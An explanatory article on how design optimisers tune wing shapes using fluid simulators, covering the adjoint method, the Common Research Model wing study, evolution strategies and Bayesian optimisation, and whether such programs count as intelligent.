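# Optimisation programs that tune wing shapes and fluid simulations, and whether they count as intelligent

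## What a design optimiser is

A design optimiser is a program that searches chosen physical parameters for the values that score best on a numeric objective. The score usually comes from a simulator, a second program that computes how a design would behave physically. Engineers use design optimisers on wings, chemical processes, building structures and electrical circuits, and the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) covers all of these with one set of methods.

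*Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* (Lyu, Kenway and Martins, 2015) describes a program that reduced a wing's drag while holding its lift fixed. The starting wing came from a NASA test geometry that resembles a modern airliner about the size of a Boeing 777. The program's output was a list of 721 numbers: 720 vertical displacements, which together bend the wing into a new shape, and one angle of attack, the tilt of the wing against the oncoming air. In simulation, the new shape reduced drag by 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 drag counts. One drag count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001, and the drag coefficient is the drag force scaled by the wing's area and by the density and speed of the air.

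The 8.5% improvement is large for a wing designed by experienced aerodynamicists, but it probably overstates the program's ability somewhat. The designers shaped the original wing to work beside a fuselage, which the benchmark leaves out, and added some features to make it more interesting for research and to protect intellectual property.

### The parts and the loop

A design variable is a number that the program may change. In the wing case, the 720 displacements apply to control points in a box-like lattice that Lyu and colleagues placed around the wing. Moving one point bends the nearby surface, much as squeezing a block of rubber distorts whatever is inside it. Other variables would have worked too. In a tutorial on the same wing for the software tool DAFoam, the variables are 192 movable points, seven twist angles and the angle of attack.

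The objective is the number that the program minimises or maximises. For Lyu and colleagues it was the drag coefficient. *A Discrete Adjoint Gas-Kinetic Scheme for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (2026) uses the ratio of lift to drag on a much smaller problem, a symmetric wing section tilted by one degree, with ten design variables. After ten rounds of changes, the lift had more than doubled and the drag had hardly changed. Because the ratio can improve through more lift or less drag, a designer who specifically wanted less drag would have needed a different objective.

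Constraints are the conditions that every acceptable design must meet. Lyu and colleagues set 769 of them. One fixes the lift coefficient at 0.5; without it, the program could cut drag by reducing lift. Another limits the pitching moment, the wing's tendency to rotate the nose up or down. A further 750 keep the wing at least a quarter as thick as the original at a grid of points across its span. One stops the internal volume from shrinking, and the last 16 keep the trailing edge and the angle of the wing root unchanged.

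The simulator estimates a wing's drag by dividing the air around it into cells and computing the flow in each, and the result depends on how many cells it uses. The original wing comes out at 211.1 drag counts with 450,560 cells and at 199.7 with 28.8 million. That gap is two-thirds as large as the drag reduction from the optimisation. The reduction varies less, from 14.7 counts on the coarse grid to about 17 on each of the finer ones. So a design optimiser can be fairly reliable at picking the better of two shapes even when the simulator's drag figures are well off.

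These parts run in a loop. The program proposes values for the design variables. The simulator deforms the wing to match, computes the flow, and returns the score (the drag) and the constrained quantities, such as lift and thickness. The program then adjusts the variables and tries again. A rigorous method stops when no nearby design that meets the constraints has a better score. Methods differ mainly in how they adjust the variables, and any cleverness is in that step. Lyu and colleagues used the adjoint method, which calculates how drag responds to every design variable with about as much computation as one extra run of the simulator.

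In symbols, the general problem is:

minimise J(u, x) over x, subject to R(u, x) = 0 and g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is the design, the full list of design variables, and u is the flow, including the velocity and pressure in every cell. J is the objective to be minimised, so an engineer who wants to maximise a quantity puts a minus sign in front of it. R is the flow equations with all terms moved to one side, so that R(u, x) = 0 only when u is a flow that the equations allow around the shape x. g is the list of constraints, each written so that it is satisfied when its value is zero or less. The minimum thickness constraint becomes a quarter of the old thickness, minus the new thickness. The fixed lift constraint takes two entries, lift minus 0.5 and 0.5 minus lift, which are both zero or less only when the lift is exactly 0.5.

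Lift depends on both the shape x and the flow u, but g(x) can leave out u because the shape determines the flow. For a given x, solving the flow equations R(u, x) = 0 gives u, and lift can then be calculated.

R and g are also enforced at different points in the loop. The simulator solves the flow equations for every proposed design, so every score is based on a flow that approximately obeys them. Most methods require only the final design to satisfy g, so the program may pass through designs that are too thin or produce too little lift.

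### The physics inside the simulator

For a wing, R is some version of the Navier–Stokes equations, the equations of motion of a viscous fluid such as air. The engineer Justin Beroz calls them "essentially Newton's second law, applied to a little fluid parcel" (quoted in Kovac, *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, 2026). A parcel of air speeds up, slows down or turns because pressure pushes on it, neighbouring parcels rub against it, or an outside force such as gravity acts on it. Newton's law gives three equations, one for each direction. IEEE's *Navier-Stokes equations* lists two more for a fluid that can be compressed, one for mass and one for energy. For most flows that interest engineers, nobody can write the solution as a formula, which is why the simulation uses cells.

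The Navier–Stokes equations were in the news in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that their solutions can break down in finite time. An internal model found the proof, and it was checked by computer. The result settled a famous mathematical question but did not change wing design. Cook (2026) pointed out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that people have solved the equations numerically for decades, and that the prize problem concerned theoretical properties of little practical interest.

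Turbulence makes airflow hard to simulate in practice. Fast air around a large wing breaks up into eddies of many sizes, and a simulator would need far too many cells to resolve the smallest. The usual method, described in COMSOL's software manual *Turbulence Modeling*, is to split the flow into a mean and fluctuations, solve for the mean, and approximate the effect of the fluctuations. Engineers call the resulting equations the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations, or RANS.

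Averaging the equations creates a problem because they contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose the air speed at some point alternates between 8 and 12 metres per second. The mean speed is 10, and its square is 100, but the mean of the two squares, 64 and 144, is 104. The missing 4 comes from the fluctuations, which averaging removes. In the full equations, these missing terms, known as the Reynolds stresses, are new unknowns with no equations of their own. This is usually called the closure problem, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Turbulence Modeling in OpenPronghorn* gives the derivation. A turbulence model is a set of approximate equations, with adjustable constants, that estimates the Reynolds stresses from the mean flow.

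Greydanus built a small simulated wind tunnel without viscosity, reasoning that the thin layer of slow air along a wing's surface matters little. The program still turned a rectangular block into a recognisable wing. Greydanus calls the result a toy, and the shortcut fails for an airliner flying near the speed of sound. Lyu and colleagues had earlier optimised wings with equations that ignore viscosity, and the resulting shapes had a sharp rise in pressure near the trailing edge, where real air would break away from the surface. When they used RANS, which accounts for viscosity, they got significantly different shapes.

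RANS is an approximation, and aircraft makers do not rely on it alone to confirm a finished design. Beroz told Kovac that roughly half the time and cost of developing a new aeroplane goes into physical prototypes and wind-tunnel work, and he blamed the software. He runs a company that specialises in turbulence, so he has a reason to stress the point.

### Design and calibration

When engineers use this loop for design, they change the object and keep the simulator as it is. They can also use it for calibration, changing constants in the simulation until its output matches measurements of an object that stays the same.

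Suppose a simulator predicts 183 drag counts for a wing and a wind tunnel measures 190. A calibration run would keep the wing fixed and adjust, for example, a constant in the turbulence model until the prediction came close to 190. This would change the predicted drag but not the wing's actual drag. If an engineer mistakenly included that constant among the design variables, the program could lower the predicted drag without changing the wing.

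θ denotes the adjustable constants of the simulation. Design means minimising J over x with θ fixed, while calibration means adjusting θ with x fixed to minimise the mismatch between computed and measured values. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) similarly divides a computer model's inputs into those that an experimenter can control and those that need calibrating.

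*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) divides the constants set by calibration into physical parameters and tuning parameters. A physical parameter, such as the stiffness of a metal, has a true value that calibration may or may not find. Tuning parameters have no direct physical meaning and serve only to build the model, so their values can be judged only by how well they work.

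The same mathematics can serve both design and calibration. *Coupling material and mechanical design processes via computer model calibration* (2019) applies a statistical calibration method to design, using performance and cost targets in place of the usual measurements. A design with less drag than its target is better than required, but a calibrated simulator that computes less drag than the wind tunnel measured is wrong.

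### Who supplies what

People decide nearly everything about the problem before the program starts, including which numbers may change, what counts as better and which limits apply. *Engineering Design Optimization* warns that these decisions have "profound effects on the outcome". Setting up the problem often takes more expertise than designing by hand. The first formulation seldom yields a practical design, so engineers look at the result, then add a constraint, drop a variable or switch to a more accurate simulator, and run the program again.

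People also choose how the program models the physics. For one wing-section problem with 40 movable points and an angle of attack, *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty* (2021) draws from five turbulence models with equal probability, because it is uncertain which one to trust.

The purposes behind the formal problem never enter the program. Greydanus wrote the objective "lift divided by drag" to get a wing, and wanted a wing because of an interest in flight. Greydanus remarks that an objective function "always seems to have a deeper objective behind it".

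The program supplies the search, which is a real contribution but a narrower one than "the computer designed a wing" suggests. Nobody at Michigan picked any of the 720 displacements, and nobody could have found them by looking, since a person can picture how a score varies with two or three variables but not with 721. At the design condition, the original wing had a shock wave across much of its span, and the finished wing has none. Shock waves do not appear in the problem statement. The program removed the shock by adjusting the design over several hundred rounds to reduce the drag calculated from the flow equations.

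It is unclear whether a program that does this is intelligent. It improved on the work of experts, but at one task that other experts had fully defined, including every constraint. It is also unclear whether it is an agent, a system that takes in observations and chooses actions over time in ways that adapt to how those actions affect its goal. The program responds to each simulated result, but its only output is a list of numbers for an engineer to read. A third question is whether it shows how advanced AI behaves or resembles such systems only in having a score to improve.

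## Optimising a wing with gradients

The gradient of the drag lists, for each design variable, the rate at which the drag changes when that variable alone changes slightly. A program with the gradient can adjust every variable at once to lower the drag. Without it, the program has to try designs and compare their scores, as evolutionary and Bayesian searches do. *Robust aerodynamic shape optimization* (He, Li and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit of such methods at about 100 variables for simulations that need as much computing as a wing's.

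The simplest way to get a gradient is finite differences. The program runs the simulator on the current shape, moves one variable slightly, runs the simulator again, and divides the change in drag by the size of the move. For the 720 shape variables of the airliner wing, one gradient takes 721 flow solves, one for the current shape and one for each moved variable. Lyu and colleagues' optimisation went through 745 rounds of changes, so at one gradient per round, finite differences would have needed more than half a million flow solves.

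The adjoint method needs one flow solve, plus one adjoint solve for each output whose gradient the program uses. The wing problem has three outputs that depend on the flow (drag, lift and pitching moment), so computing their gradients takes four solves. The other 767 constraints concern only the wing's geometry, and the program can differentiate them without a flow solve. Lyu and colleagues report that an adjoint solve takes somewhat less computation than a flow solve. The adjoint method saves computation here because the problem has many variables and few outputs that depend on the flow. With three variables and 700 such outputs, finite differences would take less computation.

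### How the adjoint method works

As before, x is the list of design variables, u is the flow, J is the objective and R(u, x) = 0 stands for the flow equations. A change in x affects J directly and also by changing the flow, so the chain rule gives

dJ/dx = ∂J/∂x + (∂J/∂u)(du/dx)

The partial derivatives, written with ∂, measure the effect of changing one argument while the other stays fixed, so they need no new flow solve. Computing du/dx, the response of the whole flow to each design variable, takes much more computation. It is a table with a row for every unknown in the flow and a column for every design variable. On the finest grid that Lyu and colleagues used, with five flow quantities and one turbulence quantity in each cell, the table would have about 173 million rows and 720 columns.

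The flow equations have to hold for the changed shape too. R therefore stays at zero as x changes, which means that

(∂R/∂u)(du/dx) + ∂R/∂x = 0

Solving this for du/dx and substituting the result into the first equation gives

dJ/dx = ∂J/∂x − (∂J/∂u)(∂R/∂u)⁻¹(∂R/∂x)

The last term multiplies a single row, the inverse of a huge square matrix, and a table with 720 columns. Working from the right means solving 720 large linear systems, one for each column. Working from the left means solving only one, because a row times a matrix is just another row. If λᵀ is that row, λ is the solution of the adjoint equation:

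(∂R/∂u)ᵀ λ = (∂J/∂u)ᵀ

and the gradient is

dJ/dx = ∂J/∂x − λᵀ(∂R/∂x)

The number of design variables now affects only the final multiplication, which takes little computation. Each output has a different ∂J/∂u and needs its own λ, so lift and pitching moment each add a solve.

*Effect of Turbulence-Closure Consistency on Airfoil Identification* (2025) derives the same gradient with a Lagrange multiplier. It adds λᵀR to the objective, which leaves the objective's value unchanged because R is zero, and then chooses the λ that cancels the dependence on u. This version and the one in *CuAD* (Joo, 2026) reverse the sign of λ without changing the gradient.

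A case with one design variable, x, and one flow unknown, u, can be worked by hand. Let the "flow equation" be (1 + x)u = 2 and the objective be J = u² + x, with the gradient taken at x = 0.

1. The flow equation gives u = 2.
2. With R = (1 + x)u − 2, ∂R/∂u is 1 + x, which equals 1, and ∂J/∂u is 2u, which equals 4. The adjoint equation is 1 × λ = 4, so λ = 4.
3. ∂J/∂x is 1 and ∂R/∂x is u, which equals 2. The gradient is 1 − 4 × 2 = −7.

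Direct substitution confirms this. Since u = 2/(1 + x), the objective is J = 4/(1 + x)² + x, and its derivative, 1 − 8/(1 + x)³, equals −7 at x = 0. Finite differences give −6.88 for a step of 0.01 and −6.99 for a step of 0.001. On a real simulator, the step cannot be made arbitrarily small, because rounding errors eventually become larger than the change in the output.

The direct effect of x on J is +1, so someone who ignored the flow's response would move x the wrong way. The value of λ is the rate at which J changes if the flow equation is slightly out of balance. Replacing the 2 in the equation with 2.01 raises J from 4 to about 4.04, an increase of four times the imbalance.

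The saving appears with a second design variable, whose gradient takes one more multiplication but no further solve. If the equation becomes (1 + x + 3y)u = 2, the flow and λ are the same as before at x = y = 0. Since ∂R/∂y = 3u = 6 and J does not depend directly on y, the gradient for y is 0 − 4 × 6 = −24.

In a real simulator, ∂R/∂u contains the derivatives of a large computer program. Engineers usually obtain them by automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to each elementary operation of the code. In reverse mode, the software works backwards from the output to the inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) points out that reverse mode is also known as backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train large neural networks. Training, like wing design, adjusts a great many numbers to improve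 a single score. The shared method explains why both kinds of program can handle so many variables, but it explains little about what either can do with them.

Approximating the derivatives can make the gradient inaccurate. Joo computed ∂R/∂u by finite differences in single precision, which many flow programs on graphics processors use. The resulting adjoint gradients were off by 45 to 75% on a difficult one-dimensional test problem and by 0.05 to 4% on a wing section near the speed of sound. With automatic differentiation at the same precision, the errors fell below 0.005% and 0.0003%, respectively.

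### From seven variables to hundreds

Early numerical wing design used very few variables. Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats (1974), in *An Assessment of Airfoil Design by Numerical Optimization*, combined existing optimisation and flow programs at NASA's Ames Research Center. Their airfoils, or wing cross-sections, were symmetric and produced no lift, and the simulated air had no viscosity. The design variables were the four or seven coefficients of a polynomial that set the airfoil's thickness from front to back. As a first test, they started the program from a shock-free shape designed with an earlier method. After three trial changes, the program returned the same shape.

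Two of their other runs, both from the same starting airfoil, show a difficulty that persists today. With only a minimum volume as a constraint, the program stopped at an airfoil that still had a shock. When they added a minimum thickness, it found one with practically no shock and almost no drag. An extra constraint can only rule out designs, so the first run must have stopped short of the best design its constraints allowed. Hicks and colleagues suspected that the space of designs either was flat or had "local minimums", designs better than any nearby but not the best overall.

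In 1978, Hicks and Henne moved on to a three-dimensional wing with 11 variables. Jameson (1988), in *Aerodynamic Design via Control Theory*, observed that their approach became "extremely expensive" as the number of parameters grew. The remedy, the adjoint method, already existed for simpler flows. Lyu et al. trace it to Olivier Pironneau, who derived adjoint equations for very slow viscous flow in 1973 and for incompressible flow without viscosity in 1974. He et al. credit Jameson with the first adjoint method in computational fluid dynamics. Jameson certainly extended the method to compressible flow, which is needed to model shock waves and therefore realistic airliner wings.

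Jameson treated the wing's surface as a control to be adjusted, and used the mathematics for controlling systems that obey partial differential equations. If g is the gradient of the objective with respect to the shape, a small change in the shape alters the objective by approximately the inner product of g with that change. If the change is −εg, for small positive ε, the objective changes by −ε(g, g), which is negative unless the gradient is zero. Every small enough step therefore improves the design, and repeating the process leads "at least to a local minimum". Jameson accepted that there might be several minima, but noted that the result would still improve on the initial design. He worked out the equations for two airfoil problems and one wing, and left how to solve them most efficiently for later.

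A decade later, Jameson and two colleagues applied the method to a wing and fuselage, using the Navier–Stokes equations, a turbulence model and a mesh of 590,000 cells.

### The Common Research Model wing

Lyu and colleagues optimised the wing from NASA's Common Research Model, a public benchmark problem that other groups have also tried. The simulated wing flies at Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound. The simulator solves the RANS equations with the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model, which adds one equation to the five for the flow.

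Before the optimisation started, a map of the gradient over the original wing's surface showed that drag was most sensitive to changes near the shock on the upper surface and near the leading edge. The pitching moment was most sensitive to changes near the root and tip.

SNOPT, a general-purpose optimiser for problems with thousands of variables and constraints, used the gradients to produce new shapes. Its method, sequential quadratic programming, replaces the real problem in each round with a simpler one that is accurate only near the current design. The constraints become straight lines, and the objective becomes a curved surface whose slope comes from the gradient. SNOPT estimates the curvature from how the gradients changed over recent rounds, since calculating it exactly would take far too much computation. Solving the simpler problem gives a direction to move in. A merit function,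 which combines the drag with a penalty for violated constraints, sets how far to move. The simulator and the adjoint solver then run on the new shape to start the next round.

SNOPT uses only local information, which consists of the values and slopes at the current design and a rough estimate of curvature from the last few designs. The physics is entirely in the simulator, so SNOPT would process the same numbers in the same way if they came from a chemical plant.

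To save time, Lyu and colleagues ran most of the rounds on a coarse mesh and used each result as the starting point on the next finer mesh.

| Mesh cells | Rounds | Processors | Hours | Processor-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 450,560 | 638 | 64 | 29.3 | 1,875 |
| 3.6 million | 89 | 256 | 20.2 | 5,171 |
| 28.8 million | 18 | 1,248 | 11.1 | 13,853 |

The last 18 rounds used two-thirds of the computing time. By the paper's estimate, doing every round on the finest mesh would have taken 16 days on 1,248 processors, 23 times as much computing time as the whole staged run.

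Removing the shock accounted for only part of the 8.5% cut in drag. The program also changed the wing's twist and sections so that the lift along the span came closer to an ellipse, which brings the drag due to lift near its theoretical minimum for this kind of wing. It thinned most of the outer wing to the lowest thickness allowed and thickened the root by up to 20%, because the root could supply the required volume with less added drag. At the tip, the finished wing's thickness is only 3.3% of its length from front to back. Lyu and colleagues call this unrealistic because a real wing that thin would need a heavy structure. When they reran the problem on the coarse mesh and forbade any thinning, the best wing had five more counts of drag, but they thought its lighter structure would probably make up for that.

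### One optimum or several

A global optimum is the best design anywhere within the constraints, while a local optimum is only better than the designs around it. Because a gradient carries no information about distant designs, SNOPT can stop at a local optimum without any indication that a better one exists.

Lyu and colleagues tested for this by starting from three random shapes as well as the original wing. They made each random shape by perturbing every design variable, which produced wavy surfaces with sharp edges. The flow solutions were probably inaccurate, but the gradients still pointed in a useful direction, and all three runs ended with smooth, shock-free wings. The final drag values were within 0.1 counts of each other. The final shapes differed by 0.4% of the mean chord (the wing's average length from front to back) according to the paper's abstract, and by up to 1.2% according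 to its main text.

The small differences between the finished designs were real, at least in the simulator. When the researchers computed the merit function along straight lines between the designs, it rose and then fell. They describe the space of designs as a bowl with a small, bumpy, flat bottom, and conclude that searching for the problem's global optimum is hardly worth the effort.

In *Multimodality in Aerodynamic Wing Design Optimization* (2017), Bons, He and colleagues got less clear-cut results on a problem with more freedom. They started with a plain rectangular wing and allowed up to 143 variables, including span, chord at each point, sweep and dihedral (the upward or downward bend of the wing). When only twist could vary, ten random starts led to the same optimum, the one classical theory predicts. Other combinations of variables gave mixed results.

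| Variables allowed to change | Flow model | Runs that converged | Optima found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chord | No viscosity | 9 | 1 |
| Chord and twist | No viscosity | 10 | 1 |
| Chord, at low lift | RANS | 3 | 2 |
| Dihedral and twist | No viscosity | 15 | 2, after mesh refinement |
| Full problem, no bending limit | No viscosity | 8 | 8 |
| Full problem, no bending limit | RANS | 4 | 3 |

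The clearest case is the winglet, the bent tip on many airliner wings. A winglet reduces drag whether it points up or down, but changing one into the other in small steps means passing through a flatter wing that is worse than either. In one RANS test, three random starts all ended with the winglet up, although the winglet-down version had less drag. In the full RANS problem, two of the optima had a bulge in the middle of the wing that added about five drag counts.

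Most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what the program could change. Lyu and colleagues kept the wing's outline fixed and let the program reshape the surface, whereas Bons and colleagues let it choose between layouts. The evidence for a single bowl is also limited, because it comes from only three random starts in 720 dimensions, all run on the coarsest mesh. Bons and colleagues found that a coarse mesh can add or hide optima. In the dihedral problem it created extra optima that merged on a finer mesh, and in the RANS chord problem it hid an optimum that the finer mesh revealed.

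### What "optimal" means

When SNOPT reports an optimum, it has found a design where, within a chosen tolerance, no small change that respects the constraints would lower the drag. The gradient of the drag itself is usually not zero there. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the constraints that the design only just meets, the condition is

∇J + μ₁∇g₁ + μ₂∇g₂ + … = 0

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the design variables. For inequality constraints, such as minimum thickness, the multipliers μ cannot be negative. In words, any small change that would still reduce the drag would also break a constraint. On the airliner wing, making the outer part even thinner would probably reduce the drag further, but the thickness limit rules it out.

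The tolerance also affects where the optimiser stops. In one run by Bons and colleagues, SNOPT stopped at a wing even though drag still fell steadily between it and another finished design. The difference was about 0.01 drag counts, too small to matter physically, but it shows that a reported optimum need not be an exact local minimum.

The result also depends on which variables people chose. With 192 shape variables instead of 720, Lyu and colleagues got a wing only 0.6 counts worse, in 40% fewer rounds. With 18 variables, it was 5.4 counts worse. Each wing is optimal only for its own set of variables and for a problem that leaves out structural weight and cost and considers a single operating point. A search can also exploit errors in the simulator, as Vanderplaats and Hicks (1976) saw when their program took advantage of the simplifications in a flow model without viscosity.

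The method reliably improves on the starting design, as measured by the simulator. When engineers are refining a good wing with a fixed outline, that improvement may be nearly all there is to gain. To choose between layouts, they need several starting points and some judgement about which ones to try.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Aircraft makers use adjoint methods on whole aircraft. Engineers at Airbus described a version in *On the Benefits of Engaging Coupled-Adjoint to Perform High-Fidelity Multipoint Aircraft Shape* (2021) that also accounts for how a wing bends under load, which changes with its shape. Airbus now develops a flow program called CODA with ONERA and DLR, the French and German aerospace research centres. Büchner, Kasielke and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Differentiation Framework of the CFD Software by ONERA, DLR, Airbus (CODA)*, tested CODA's adjoint capabilities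 on the Common Research Model with its fuselage attached. Their largest mesh had 1.2 billion unknowns, about seven times as many as the finest grid in the 2015 optimisation. They were testing how well the software scales and did not produce a finished design.

Complete optimisations are often much smaller. In *Towards Aero-Structural Optimization Using the New CFD Software by ONERA, DLR, Airbus*, Widhalm, Volle and colleagues (2025) used CODA to improve the lift-to-drag ratio of the DLR-F25, a concept for a short-to-medium-range airliner with a 45-metre span. They used 53 shape variables and a mesh of about a million points. A flow solve took 14 minutes, each of two adjoint solves took 7.6 minutes, and the remaining derivatives took another 4.3 minutes. Computing a single gradient by finite differences would have required 53 extra flow solves, which would have taken more than 12 hours. The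 whole optimisation took 16 hours for 30 cycles.

Such runs still need supervision. The usual causes of failure, according to He and colleagues, are flow solvers that do not converge, inaccurate gradients, meshes that break when the shape changes too much, and a poor choice of design variables. Widhalm and colleagues also ran the DLR-F25 problem with TAU, an older DLR flow program. The two optimisations behaved very differently, and the team does not yet know why.

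## Searching without gradients

The adjoint method requires accurate derivatives of the simulator, which are not always available. Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan (2025), in *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions*, point out that adjoint solvers may not converge on a poor mesh. They also expect trouble with simulations that compute the larger turbulent eddies instead of averaging them, and with hypersonic flows in which the air reacts chemically. Physical experiments have no code to differentiate.

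### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy needs only a way to tell which of two designs is better. The simplest version keeps one design at a time:

1. Start with any design and measure its score.
2. Copy it and change all the variables at random, making small changes more often than large ones.
3. Measure the copy's score.
4. If the copy is better, keep it and discard the original. Otherwise discard the copy.
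5. Go back to step 2, and stop when improvements become rare.

Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert developed this method as students at the Technical University of Berlin. They had no simulator or computer for the job. On 12 June 1964 they tried the method in a wind tunnel, on a model made of six flat plates joined in a row by five adjustable hinges. Each hinge had 51 settings, so the model could take 345,025,251 shapes. *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), a history that Schwefel corrected, describes how they made the random changes with children's playing chips that had a plus on one side and a minus on the other. In the simplest scheme, with two chips, two pluses moved a hinge one way, two minuses moved it the other way, and a mixed pair left it where it was. The students set the hinges by hand, measured the drag, and went back to the old shape if the new one was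 no better.

They chose this problem because they thought they knew the answer, a flat plate lined up with the airflow. Some critics predicted that a random search would need years or even millions of years, but it ended at a nearly flat shape. Rechenberg had tried two more systematic methods, adjusting one plate at a time and following an approximate gradient, but these always ended at a curved shape far from flat, according to Gazzola, Vasilyev and Koumoutsakos (2010), in *Shape optimization for drag reduction in linked bodies using evolution strategies*. This is probably because some improvements require two hinges to move together, and moving either one alone increases the drag.

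The final shape still had a slight bend. *Evolutionary Computation Classics* attributes the bend to drag measurements that were too imprecise to tell flat from nearly flat. Gazzola and colleagues repeated the experiment in simulation and found that a slightly corrugated plate had less drag than a flat one, with coefficients of 0.2867 and 0.2966. In their simulation, the bends create small vortices that weaken the larger ones behind the plate. This makes it plausible that the students' search had found a better shape than the flat plate they were checking it against. It doesn't prove it, because the simulated shape differed from Rechenberg's, the simulation was two-dimensional, and nobody recorded the exact flow conditions in the tunnel.

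If the random changes are too small, progress is slow, and if they are too large, nearly every copy is worse. Rechenberg's later "1/5 success rule" increases the step size when more than a fifth of the copies are improvements and reduces it when fewer are. Schwefel found in his 1965 diploma thesis that a search restricted to fixed steps could get stuck at designs that were not even local optima. The group then switched to continuous changes.

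Gazzola and colleagues used a modern descendant called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In each round, it draws a population of designs from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and ranks them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best designs, stretches it along directions that recently produced good designs, and adjusts its overall width. With 200 designs per round, the plate took six rounds, or 1,200 simulations. These used about 80,000 processor-hours for five variables, nearly four times what Lyu and colleagues used for a wing with 721 variables. The simulators were very different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows why engineers prefer gradients when they can get them.

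An evolution strategy has very little information about its problem. CMA-ES stores roughly where good designs have been, but it uses only the ranking of the scores, so squaring every drag figure would not change the search.

This also makes the method usable where no theory exists. Schwefel and a colleague, Klockgether, later improved a nozzle in which hot water flashes into steam, a process that nobody could simulate at the time. They assembled each nozzle from conical pieces 10 millimetres long and tested it. About 200 trials produced 45 improvements. Some of their random changes added or removed a piece, and gradients can't be used to find such changes because they alter the number of design variables.

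NASA flew an antenna designed by evolutionary search in March 2006, on the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. In one of their programs, Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and colleagues at the agency's Ames Research Center represented each antenna as a list of building instructions, such as "extend the wire by this much" or "turn by this angle". An electromagnetic simulator scored each design, mainly on signal strength over the required range of directions and on how well the antenna matched the radio's circuit. The program then varied and recombined the better designs. When the mission's orbit changed, the team revised the requirements and evolved a new antenna, shaped like a bent paper clip, in about a month.

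The team also tested antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, with one on top and one underneath. The efficiency, or share of power radiated rather than lost, was 38% with two conventional helical antennas and 93% with two evolved ones. Physical measurements therefore supported the simulator's scores, at least for this pair of designs. People still chose the frequencies, the size limits and the scoring formula.

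### Bayesian optimisation

Evolution strategies make little use of old results. When a single simulation takes hours, it makes sense to keep every result and use all of them to choose the next design. Bayesian optimisation does this with a surrogate model, a cheap approximation of the simulator:

1. Run the simulator on a few designs spread across the allowed range.
2. Fit a probabilistic surrogate to all the results so far. For any untried design, it gives a predicted score and an uncertainty.
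3. Use these to calculate how much each untried design can be expected to improve on the best score so far.
4. Run the simulator on the design with the highest expected improvement, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs have correlated scores. Suppose that, before any runs, the drag of every design has an expected value m and a standard deviation s. One exact simulation then gives a drag of y. For another design whose drag has correlation ρ with the first, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ become

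μ = m + ρ(y − m) and σ = s√(1 − ρ²)

With more runs, the formulas use matrices of correlations, but the principle is the same. A design close to a tested one gets a prediction near the tested result, with little uncertainty, while the test hardly changes the prediction for a distant design.

If b is the lowest drag so far and Y is the unknown drag of a candidate, the expected improvement is

EI = E[max(0, b − Y)] = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (b − μ)/σ

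Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A candidate can score well because its predicted drag is low or because its drag is very uncertain.

For example, if m = 200 drag counts, s = 10 and the first run gives 190, then b = 190. The table compares three candidates for the second run.

| Candidate | Correlation with first design | Predicted drag | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
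| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost identical | 0.99 | 190.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Fairly similar | 0.8 | 192 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very different | 0.1 | 199 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

The program picks the fairly similar design, even though its predicted drag is worse than the 190 from the first run. The almost identical design can hardly be much better than the first, and the very different one will probably be much worse. If the second run gives 188, b drops to 188, and the program refits the surrogate to both results before choosing again.

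The surrogate predicts the score, here drag, from the design variables and contains no physics, so the same program could tune a recipe. Like SNOPT's approximation, it is updated with new results, but it covers the whole range of designs and includes an estimate of the uncertainty in its predictions. Its main weakness is that covering the range of designs takes more runs as the number of variables grows, and Plaban and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian processes scale poorly.

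### How they compare with gradient methods

Plaban and colleagues tested four gradient-based methods against three that use no gradients. Those three were Bayesian optimisation; Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of designs by repeatedly replacing the worst one; and COBYLA, which fits straight-line approximations to recent results. Drag was the objective in every test. In the unconstrained tests, the NACA 0012 airfoil had 4, 8 or 16 variables, the RAE 2822 airfoil had between 4 and 32, and the ONERA M6 wing had 12.

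| Shape | Flow model | Without constraints | With constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NACA 0012 | No viscosity | Three gradient methods needed the fewest rounds; Bayesian optimisation was about level per evaluation | Not tested |
| RAE 2822 | RANS | Bayesian optimisation and Nelder–Mead found the lowest drag | Bayesian optimisation and COBYLA found the lowest drag |
| ONERA M6 | No viscosity | Bayesian optimisation found the lowest drag, with the fewest evaluations | Bayesian optimisation and COBYLA did best, and the former was faster |

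The tests with constraints are closer to real design work, because they fixed the lift.

Gradients provide extra information that ought to help, but they were not always reliable here, which makes the results less surprising. The adjoint solver that computed them occasionally failed to converge, and on the RAE 2822 two of the gradient methods stopped early, with little reduction in drag. Each gradient method also had only one starting point, the best of the designs used to start Bayesian optimisation. The comparison favoured the gradient methods in one way, because it counted a gradient as taking no longer to compute than a flow solve, although the adjoint solver tended to be slower.

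The study therefore makes a good case for Bayesian optimisation on problems with at most a few dozen variables and unreliable gradients. It offers little evidence about a wing with 720 shape variables and a well-tested adjoint solver. Its largest problem had 32 variables, well below the limit of about 100 that He and colleagues suggest for gradient-free methods, and the team left larger problems for later work.

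### Learned simulators

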